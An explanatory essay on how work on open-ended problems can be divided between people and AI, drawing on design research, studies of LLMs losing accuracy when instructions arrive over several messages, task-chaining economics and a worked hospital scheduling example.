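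There are some early signs of the widening. In a university debating competition, ChatGPT helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer, but it improved stronger debaters' refutation and credibility. In a Kenyan study, AI business advice did not help the weakest small firms. An older example is more directly about framing. When Microsoft's Kinect sensor gave researchers cheap machine vision, specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who were better at seeing uses for it benefited more.

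None of this evidence isolates framing. Firms may want experienced managers because they find good problems, coordinate people, catch mistakes or take the blame. The databases that researchers use to estimate which jobs AI will affect don't show which of these reasons matter, because they rarely list noticing an opportunity as a task.

The models give people more reason to learn one field's problems well than to study problem framing in general. A nurse on a hospital ward sees needs that nobody has recorded, can often tell whether a proposed solution would work, and may have the authority to try it. If AI learns to notice the same needs, the nurse's knowledge of what works on the ward may still help check its proposals. A consultant who only writes clear problem statements has fewer other ways to contribute if AI learns to write them.

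## Can framing a problem be separated from solving it?

Handing over a problem statement requires finishing it before the solving starts. Design researchers doubt that this is possible for many open problems, because people often learn what they want by looking at attempted solutions. If they are right, even careful preparation may not produce a finished specification to give to an AI for these problems.

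### Learning the problem from attempted solutions

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), the philosopher Donald Schön argued that professionals decide what their problem is while they work on a solution. In his best-known example, an architecture student named Petra discussed her design for a primary school on a sloping site with her teacher, Quist. Her six separate classrooms were too small to do much with, so she had regrouped them into L-shapes. The new layout put neighbouring year groups together, which she said was closer to what she wanted educationally anyway. She may have had this aim all along or recognised it only when she saw the drawing, but it had not guided her first layout. Quist then advised her to impose a geometry on the slope, even an arbitrary one, because she could always change it later.

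Dorst and Cross (2001) studied nine experienced industrial designers who were asked to create a litter disposal system for a Dutch train, and concluded that a design problem and its solution develop together, which they call co-evolution. Suppose a designer starts by planning a bigger bin. While sketching it, the designer notices that newspapers would take up most of the space. Other passengers might want to read them, so the designer adds a rack. The problem now includes how to pass newspapers on, and the bin can be smaller than the original. A brief that asked for the best possible bigger bin would have ruled out this design.

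*Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found regular episodes of co-evolution in a design team's work too, and the team leader often started them. Such studies describe what designers do, but they don't establish that designers would do worse if they had to finish the brief first.

The argument also doesn't apply to every problem. Simon thought that people restructure problems while solving them, but the statement of the Riemann hypothesis has stayed the same for 167 years while mathematicians have tried to prove it. The argument matters most when the goal is undecided, as it is for the town library's opening hours.

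### Finding a need and its solution together

Sometimes people may not formulate a problem at all. In *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"* (2016), von Hippel and von Krogh argue that people can discover a need and its solution at the same moment. Their main example is the rolling suitcase. In 1970, Bernard Sadow was carrying two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker easily rolling a machine on a wheeled skid. He told his wife that luggage needed the same thing. Back at the luggage company where he worked, he put casters and a strap on a suitcase.

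On this account, Sadow only had to judge whether the benefit of wheels was worth their cost, without first stating a problem and searching for solutions. A sceptic could reply that Sadow already had a problem when he was carrying two heavy suitcases, even if he hadn't put it into words. But if he had written the problem down, he might have looked for lighter materials or better handles.

Von Hippel and von Krogh also note that a fixed problem statement can exclude good solutions. A firm that asks for a cheaper way to make chemical X will not learn that a different production process could eliminate the need for the chemical. In an earlier study, von Hippel and Tyre followed two new factory machines that engineers had built to fixed specifications. Both failed repeatedly in use, most often because the specifications lacked information about conditions in the factory.

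Von Hippel and von Krogh admit that they have only illustrative examples of need-solution pairs. They also expect formulating the problem first to work better when constraints leave few needs worth considering, and they grant that a fixed problem statement helps when one group hands work to another. *Need-solution pair recognition by household sector individuals* (Stock-Homburg, Heald and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which people discovered more need-solution pairs than solutions to problems they had identified first, when the objects around them were unfamiliar and nobody had told them to solve a particular problem. Those conditions favour chance discoveries, so the result shows that such discoveries happen, but not that relying on them is a better way to run a project.

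An AI that only solves the problems people give it would never suggest wheels to someone who asked for a better handle. But people could ask an AI to propose changes nobody had requested, and judge the proposals as Sadow judged the skid.

### What people write for a colleague and for an AI

People who delegate long projects to AI may write detailed instructions before they know what they want. In the Google DeepMind study *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 16 professionals each chose a project that would take months, such as a gesture-controlled musical instrument or a home renovation. They spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI. The descriptions averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI.

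All 16 participants prescribed what the AI should produce, and half told it which sources to use. Many also told it when to stop and check in. They gave the colleague a direction and often invited them to help decide the rest. Participants expected an AI to follow instructions to the letter and to keep going where a colleague would stop to think. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would know to pick something simpler.

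Yet participants said that people often don't know exactly what they want at the start. One felt that giving the AI a long list of instructions had a kind of "finality". They wanted an AI that would question the goal and help them write the specification.

A study this small can identify a habit and people's reasons for it, but it can't measure how common the habit is. Finding the same habit in all 16 participants would be good evidence that at least 83% of the population shared it if they had been a random sample, but the researchers deliberately recruited experienced AI users from their own institution. Asking each person for two versions may also have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference. Nobody carried out the projects, so the study doesn't show whether detailed instructions work better than a broad direction.

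### Instructions that arrive over several messages

If people work out what they want as they go along, the AI has to work from instructions that arrive in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well LLMs do this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving school maths problems, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message.

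In one problem, Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the problem first leaves out the melting, a model may answer that he needs three hours. Because 8 snowballs melt every hour, he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. To correct its answer when the melting is added, the model has to abandon the one it has already given.

Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages than when they were complete from the start. Rewording explains little of this loss, because the models scored about 95% as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original wording. The models mostly became less reliable. Over ten attempts at the same task, their better scores fell by 16%, while the gap between their better and worse scores more than doubled. They tended to offer full solutions too early, guess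 the missing details, and then rely on those solutions when new information arrived.

Models in 2026 still have this weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, although some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found losses of 14 to 22 percentage points among five models, with GPT-5.6 Luna losing the least.

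In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change partway through some conversations. The table shows average results for eight models on 414 tasks.

| How the model received the task | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Complete, in one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces, over several messages | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with extra clarification that changed nothing | 51.0% |
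| In pieces, with a change that the user accepted | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user rejected | 47.4% |

Models did worst when the user considered a change and decided against it, and their new mistakes often included the rejected idea. This is a serious drawback for people who frame problems by thinking aloud.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 30 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment but 14 in Li and colleagues', which included two more kinds of task. On Chen and colleagues' coding tasks, its score fell only from 96% to 93%. On their database tasks, five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% despite large differences in strength, so something in the test itself may have limited their scores. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

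The users in these experiments were simulated, and real ones may be harder to follow. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may be because the follow-up questions were harder.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can still solve the task but misunderstand what the user wants. They had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, which recovered much of the lost performance. They also argue that larger models cannot fix the problem, because users leave out information the model needs. That may be true of many real conversations, but in Laban and colleagues' test the model has all the information by the end. The smaller losses on coding tasks also suggest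 that developers can reduce the problem.

Deleting the model's earlier attempts is only a partial remedy. When Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", about half of its failures on tasks with a right answer became successes, but 15% of its successes became failures. The earlier replies evidently contained useful work as well as mistakes.

A sensible compromise is to explore the problem with the AI in one conversation, write down what was decided, and start a new conversation with those notes. This lets people develop the specification by trying solutions, rather than having to finish it before they see any. Laban and colleagues recommend something similar when a conversation goes wrong.

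### Does cheap solving make framing easier?

If people learn what they want from attempted solutions, making attempts easier should help them frame problems. Software developers have long given users a rough working version and let them revise their requirements after trying it. AI makes it practical to do this with several framings at once. One participant in the DeepMind study said that a human team has to choose one of several exciting projects, while AI could do them all and let people look at the outcomes.

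A simple search model shows how much this could help. Suppose each way of framing the library's problem leads to a timetable worth between 0 and 100 points to the town, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that the director can judge a timetable's value on seeing it. If the best timetable so far is worth x, trying one more framing adds an average of (100 − x)²/200 points. The director should continue while this average gain outweighs the effort of another try.

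| Cost of each try | Stop at a timetable worth at least | Average number of tries | Average value of the chosen timetable | Average value after costs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 40 | 1.7 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 90 |

Easier solving thus more than doubles the value left after subtracting effort, but only if the director becomes more demanding. A director who still accepts the first timetable worth at least 40 points gets an average of 70, or about 69 after subtracting effort. This director spends less effort on drafting but misses the other 21 points, which come from finding a better framing.

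People may settle on a framing too early. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, cites an experiment in which designers who saw AI-generated examples were more likely to fixate on them. AI may not correct this, since the models that Laban and colleagues tested also relied too heavily on their own early answers. A team can guard against early fixation by deciding in advance how many framings to try and starting a separate conversation for each, so that the first output does not influence the rest. Asking for rough sketches also helps, because a polished timetable can look finished even if it solves the wrong problem.

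The model also rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that the framings are independent, but several framings from one AI may be variations on the same idea. The second is that the director can judge a timetable by reading it. The factory machines' faults appeared only in use. Similarly, AI can draft ten timetables in an afternoon, but the library may have to try one for a winter before its faults appear.

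### Do people who stop solving lose the skill to frame?

Petra learned something about her school by drawing it. If an AI had drawn every layout, she might not have learned what makes a layout work, which could have made her worse at deciding what to ask for. Ting and colleagues have the same worry about scientists.

Evidence on learning gives this worry some support. Heydari describes a field experiment in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but did worse once it was taken away than students who had never used it. A tutoring version with guidance from teachers largely prevented this harm. Heydari adds that giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill. But the experiment measured how well students did the work themselves, not how well they framed problems.

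Delegating work to AI could improve how people frame problems. Someone who compares fifty timetables and sees how several work out may learn more about what a library needs than someone who drafts three by hand. This depends on seeing the results, so a director who approves a timetable but never hears from the front desk will learn little, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

A direct test would follow two groups of trainees for a year. One would solve problems by hand, while the other would specify them for an AI and compare its solutions. Both groups would then frame the same new problems without AI, and experts would judge the framings without knowing which group each trainee was in. Until such evidence exists, it makes sense for people learning a field to keep solving some of its problems themselves, even when an AI could solve them faster.

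## How can the work on a complex problem be divided in practice?

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from examples and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine, calculating, and doing many things at once. The list suggests a simple rule of giving each function to whichever does it better.

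Much of the human half of the list is now out of date, since AI recognises patterns in mammograms and recalls facts from a far larger store than anyone's memory. The rule would be flawed even with an updated list, because it covers each function separately and leaves out the overhead of passing work back and forth.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about the opposite approach, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. People also have to watch the machine, although they cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. When the machine fails, they must take over a difficult job that they no longer practise.

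Fitts and Bainbridge wrote mainly about systems whose purpose nobody disputed. An aircraft has to land safely, and a chemical plant has to stay at the right temperature. Fitts's list and Bainbridge's warning don't help much when people haven't yet agreed on what the work is for.

### Whose wait counts?

Suppose a hospital wants shorter waits in its emergency department. (The figures here are invented.) Doctors treat patients in immediate danger at once, whatever the schedule. Of the other 100 patients who arrive each day, 20 have urgent problems, such as suspected appendicitis, and 80 have minor ones, such as sprained ankles.

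The hospital's board hasn't said whose wait it wants to shorten, so an AI drafts two schedules for the board to compare. Schedule A reserves some doctors for minor cases. Under Schedule B, every doctor takes the most urgent patient waiting.

| | Average wait, urgent patients | Average wait, minor cases | Average wait, all 100 patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Schedule A | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |
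| Schedule B | 20 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes |

Schedule A is better for keeping the average wait short, and Schedule B is better for seeing urgent patients quickly. These goals often conflict because minor cases take less time. If one patient needs an hour and three need ten minutes each, the average wait is 15 minutes when the doctor sees the three short cases first and 52.5 minutes when the doctor sees the long case first.

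The board could count each minute of an urgent patient's wait as w minutes of a minor patient's. The total daily wait is then 20 × 60 × w + 80 × 40 = 1,200w + 3,200 under Schedule A, and 400w + 5,600 under Schedule B. These are equal when w = 3, so the board doesn't need an exact value of w, only a decision on whether an urgent patient's minute matters more than three times as much as a minor patient's. An AI can find this threshold, but the board is accountable for the choice.

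Suppose the board hears from patients and staff and settles on w = 5. It also decides that every schedule must ensure that patients in immediate danger never wait, that no doctor works more than ten hours or returns after less than eleven hours' rest, and that no other ward loses staff. The hospital can now state its scheduling problem as choosing each doctor's hours and the order of patients to minimise the weighted wait within those limits. A program can check whether a schedule meets the limits and estimate the waits by replaying last year's arrivals. The weighted wait is 7,600 for Schedule B and 9,200 for Schedule A, so B is better.

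### Modular and sequenced tasks

Two tasks are modular if each can proceed independently. The hospital could redesign its waiting-room signs while somebody else drafts the schedule. Tasks are sequenced if the result of one shapes the next, as the board's priorities shape the schedule.

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, simulated both kinds. Each task is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and the payoff depends on how the decisions fit together. The simulated AI handles more decisions than the simulated person and gives equal weight to all its earlier ones. The simulated person is meant to rely more on recent decisions, like someone who settles for a good enough answer. A parameter, C, sets how many of the first worker's decisions the second worker starts from, and the tasks are modular when C is zero.

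On modular tasks, the AI mostly made the person's contribution less valuable, though the two complemented each other in some settings. On sequenced tasks, the payoff was highest when a high-performing person went first, the AI built on that work, and the tasks were closely linked. When the AI went first and the tasks were very closely linked, the payoff fell sharply because the person gave too much weight to the latest decisions. If the person who went first performed badly, an AI that searched at random did better than one that searched systematically, because it was less tied to that person's mistakes.

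This gives some support to having people set the direction before AI refines it, but only if they set it well. The evidence is also weak, because formulas represent both the person and the AI, and nobody has checked that real people or AI models behave like those formulas. The formula printed for the person gives older decisions more weight, contrary to the description. That may be a misprint, but the results about people depend on the formula.

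### What does a handoff cost?

When AI does one step of a job, someone usually has to explain the step and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, a person may need to explain and check only once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model around this saving. It uses the term "chain" for a run of AI steps with a single check at the end.

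Suppose one attempt takes a person t minutes to request and check, and succeeds with probability q. If the person repeats the attempt until it succeeds, the expected time is t/q. A chain of steps succeeds only if every step does, so its q is the product of the steps' probabilities, but its t is the time to check only the last step.

The table uses numbers from one of their examples, with hospital tasks added to make them concrete.

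| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to request and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean up last year's arrival records | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Interpret unusual codes in the records | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Forecast arrivals for each hour | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and AI should do only the forecast. Cleaning the records takes 25 minutes by hand and 25/0.95 = 26.3 minutes with AI. Interpreting the codes takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5/0.3 = 11.7 minutes with AI. The forecast takes 4/0.9 = 4.4 minutes with AI, which brings the total to 35.4 minutes.

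If AI does all three steps, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%. The person needs about 3.9 attempts on average, but each takes only 4 minutes to request and check, for a total of about 15.6 minutes. It is therefore best to have AI interpret the codes too, even though a person does that step faster. Keeping that step for a person would break the chain, and somebody would have to clean the records by hand or check them separately.

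The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. Putting the two suitable steps next to each other lets AI do them as a chain, which cuts the total to 24.2 minutes. A hospital that wants to use more AI may gain more from rearranging its steps than from looking for another one to automate.

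A small improvement in AI can also change the best way to divide a whole job. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues vary the AI's quality from 0 to 1. The cheapest plan uses no AI when quality is below 0.5, gives the AI one step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and gives it both steps above that.

Some evidence suggests that people already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on AI use with two sets of workflows, one ordered by practitioners and the other by a language model. In both sets, AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the step if it also did the neighbouring ones. This makes it less likely that AI does consecutive steps only because they resemble each other.

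The calculation makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that attempts are independent, but a model that misreads a code once may misread it every time. The second is that the final check catches mistakes from anywhere in the chain. Comparing the forecast with a few weeks of arrivals that the hospital held back would expose many errors in the records, but it would not reveal a bad choice of whose wait counts. The chain should therefore stop for the board to make that choice, even though the extra handoff takes time.

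#### Passing work between people

Handoffs between people also take time, because whoever takes over has to learn what the last person did and why. In the model, a firm pays each worker for every skill their job requires during every hour they work. Suppose four hours of work on the hospital's schedule need a doctor's skills, worth £60 an hour, and two hours need a clerk's, worth £20 an hour. One person with both sets of skills would cost £80 × 6 = £480. A doctor and a clerk would cost £60 × 4 + £20 × 2 = £280, plus £60 for every hour the doctor spends handing over. Splitting the job is therefore cheaper if the handover takes less than 3 hours and 20 minutes.

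Demirer and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why professors wipe their own boards. A cleaner would cost less per minute, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found one and explained what to do.

They note that work is easier to hand over at certain points, such as when a specification has been signed off. This favours a handoff between framing and solving, provided the specification really is finished. If the board is still working out what it wants, the AI will keep returning drafts with questions, and the hospital will have to repeat the handoff several times.

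### Changing the division during the work

A fixed division can also fail because the situation changes. In another of Salıkutluk's experiments, 50 people ran an office with an AI agent in a computer game, earning points by filing documents, shelving books and throwing away rubbish. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could fetch their labels, but either could shelve books or answer the door to accept a delivery. The person could not see the whole room, so they sometimes missed the doorbell.

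Ten people worked with each of five versions of the agent. One waited for commands, one asked for instructions when a problem or something more urgent came up, one suggested an action and waited for approval, and one acted and then informed the person. The fifth switched among these behaviours based on how confident it was, how serious a failure would be, what the person seemed to be doing, whether the agent or the person was better at the task, and whether the person would have to change plans. For example, it fetched a label if it was confident about the colour, suggested one if it was less sure, and asked if it had low confidence.

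Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, at 220. The agent that acted first averaged 211, and the other three averaged between 197 and 206. None of these differences was statistically significant, and scores with the adaptive agent typically varied by about 36 points from one session to the next. This is a reason to try adaptive agents, but it does not establish that they improve scores. The clearer benefit was that teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the adaptive agent or the one that acted first than with the other three.

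The agent that only asked for instructions sent over 2,000 messages in 30 eight-minute sessions, and people responded to 27% of them. Some said they had missed its messages because they were busy. People also disliked suggestions to change their own actions, and several felt these interrupted their work. Asking can therefore disrupt people's work beyond the time it takes to answer, and an agent that asks too often may get no answer to an important question.

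The hospital could use similar rules when a doctor calls in sick. The AI might arrange a swap by itself if both doctors have volunteered and the new schedule breaks no limits. If the swap would lengthen waits for urgent care, the AI could propose it to the manager on duty. If every option breaks a limit, the AI should wake the person with the authority to decide. These rules depend on facts that a program can check. That is safer than relying on the AI's confidence, since confidence was a poor guide in the routing experiments.

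### Does the AI actually succeed at the step?

Even a well-specified step may be a poor one to give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do the work of the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

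Someone going only by how well the tasks were specified would probably have predicted the reverse. Code for serving a model can have fairly definite tests, such as correct output and speed. A request to watch a training run for "problems" leaves more open, because somebody has to decide which oddities matter. The gap doesn't show that openness is harmless, since the tasks may also have differed in length and difficulty, but it does show that specification alone isn't enough to predict whether an agent will succeed.

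An agent with a low success rate on its own can still be useful with a person's help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the complex coding tasks, but that figure includes any task that an agent finished after one correction from a person. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

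Success rates also go out of date quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in what its researchers gave the agents.

If each attempt takes t minutes to request and check, and the success rate is q, a successful result takes t/q minutes of a person's time on average. When t is 15, that is 19 minutes at a success rate of 79% and an hour at 25%. If doing the work by hand takes 40 minutes, a person should use the agent at the 79% rate but not at the 25% rate, unless a small correction can fix most of the failures.

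The hospital can keep its own record of how often the AI's schedules pass the checks and how long staff spend correcting them. A short record gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 15 of 20 schedules pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

### Should people keep work they enjoy?

A division that gives the best results may leave people with the least pleasant work. If AI drafts the schedules and staff only check them, the staff may end up doing the kind of monitoring Bainbridge warned about instead of solving a puzzle they enjoyed.

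In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to act as managers. Each made 63 choices about whether to give a project to an employee or an AI. They saw how accurate the employee and the AI were likely to be, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

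People gave up some accuracy for the employee's enjoyment. In the first experiment, where people weren't told how important the projects were, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one percentage point of accuracy. People gave more weight to sparing an employee unpleasant work than to providing enjoyable work. In the second experiment, offsetting one percentage point of accuracy took 3.0 points of enjoyment when the stakes were low and 6.1 when they were high.

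Suppose the hospital needs a leaflet, and an AI would be 5 points more accurate than a nurse who would enjoy writing it 25 points more than the usual work. At the low-stakes rate, 15 points of enjoyment are enough to offset the difference, so the nurse should write it. At the high-stakes rate, it takes about 31, so the AI should. A leaflet about parking could go to the nurse and one about drug doses to the AI. (This ignores any general preference for people or for AI.)

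The participants were recruited online and knew figures that real managers would have to guess. They didn't have to live with an unhappy employee or explain a mistake to a patient. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people think enjoyment should count than it is evidence of how much managers would sacrifice for it. The researchers also told participants that the accuracy figures already took effort into account. In a real hospital, a bored checker may miss more errors, so giving people work they like could also improve the results.

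A manager who asks an AI to divide the work may get a different balance between accuracy and enjoyment than a person would choose. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, and nearly all of them changed their answers more sharply with the stakes than people did. At high stakes, five never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. A hospital that uses a model to allocate tasks should therefore tell it how much weight to give enjoyment.

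### Trying the schedule and revising the goal

The hospital tries Schedule B for a month. Urgent patients wait less, as the program predicted, but the front desk notices that 12 of the 80 patients with minor problems now leave untreated each day. The department records waits only for patients a doctor has seen. If those 12 would have waited 130 minutes each, leaving them out lowers the recorded average for minor cases from 70 minutes to 59, even if no one is seen sooner. The recorded average is no longer a good measure of the goal, much as medical cost was a poor measure of medical need.

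The board changes the measure so that patients who leave count as if they had stayed. A nurse then points out that experienced nurses could treat most sprains themselves. No search would have found this, because the scheduling problem included only doctors' hours. The hospital adds the nurses' hours to the problem, and the AI finds Schedule C, under which urgent patients wait 25 minutes on average and minor cases wait 55. The average wait for all patients is 49 minutes, and the weighted total falls from 7,600 to 20 × 25 × 5 + 80 × 55 = 6,900.

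Schedule B would still be better if a minute of an urgent patient's wait counted more than 12 times as much as a minor patient's. Schedule C also uses nurses who could have done other work, so the board has to decide whether the shorter waits are worth giving up that work.

The table divides the hospital's work by step. The columns for the cost of an error and the cost of asking come from the earlier rule about when a question is worth asking. The AI does the records, forecast and search as one chain because a person can check them together.

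| Step | Who has the missing information? | Can anyone check the result? | Cost of an error | Cost of asking | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whose wait counts | Nobody until the board decides | No definite test | High; patients may come to harm | High; needs meetings and a hearing for those affected | The board, using options drafted by AI |
| Set the limits | Doctors, lawyers and the personnel office | Partly, against contracts and the law | High | Low; one list of questions | Staff supply the limits, AI looks for gaps, and the board approves them |
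| Prepare records, forecast arrivals and find a schedule | Mostly in the records; a clerk knows the odd codes | Yes, with held-back data and a program that tests the limits | Low before anyone uses the schedule | Low if AI groups its questions | AI, while its measured success justifies the checking time |
| Try the schedule | Patients and front-line staff | Only in use | Moderate if the hospital can stop the trial quickly | Moderate; staff are busy | Staff run the trial, and AI reports warning signs agreed in advance |
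| Cover a sudden absence | The doctors available | Yes for the limits, less so for the effect on patients | Low for a routine swap, high if cover is unsafe | High at night | AI for routine swaps; the manager on duty for the rest |
| Revise the goal | Staff and patients know what went wrong; the board must decide what to change | No definite test | High | Moderate; the trial has narrowed the question | The board, after AI works out what each change would do |
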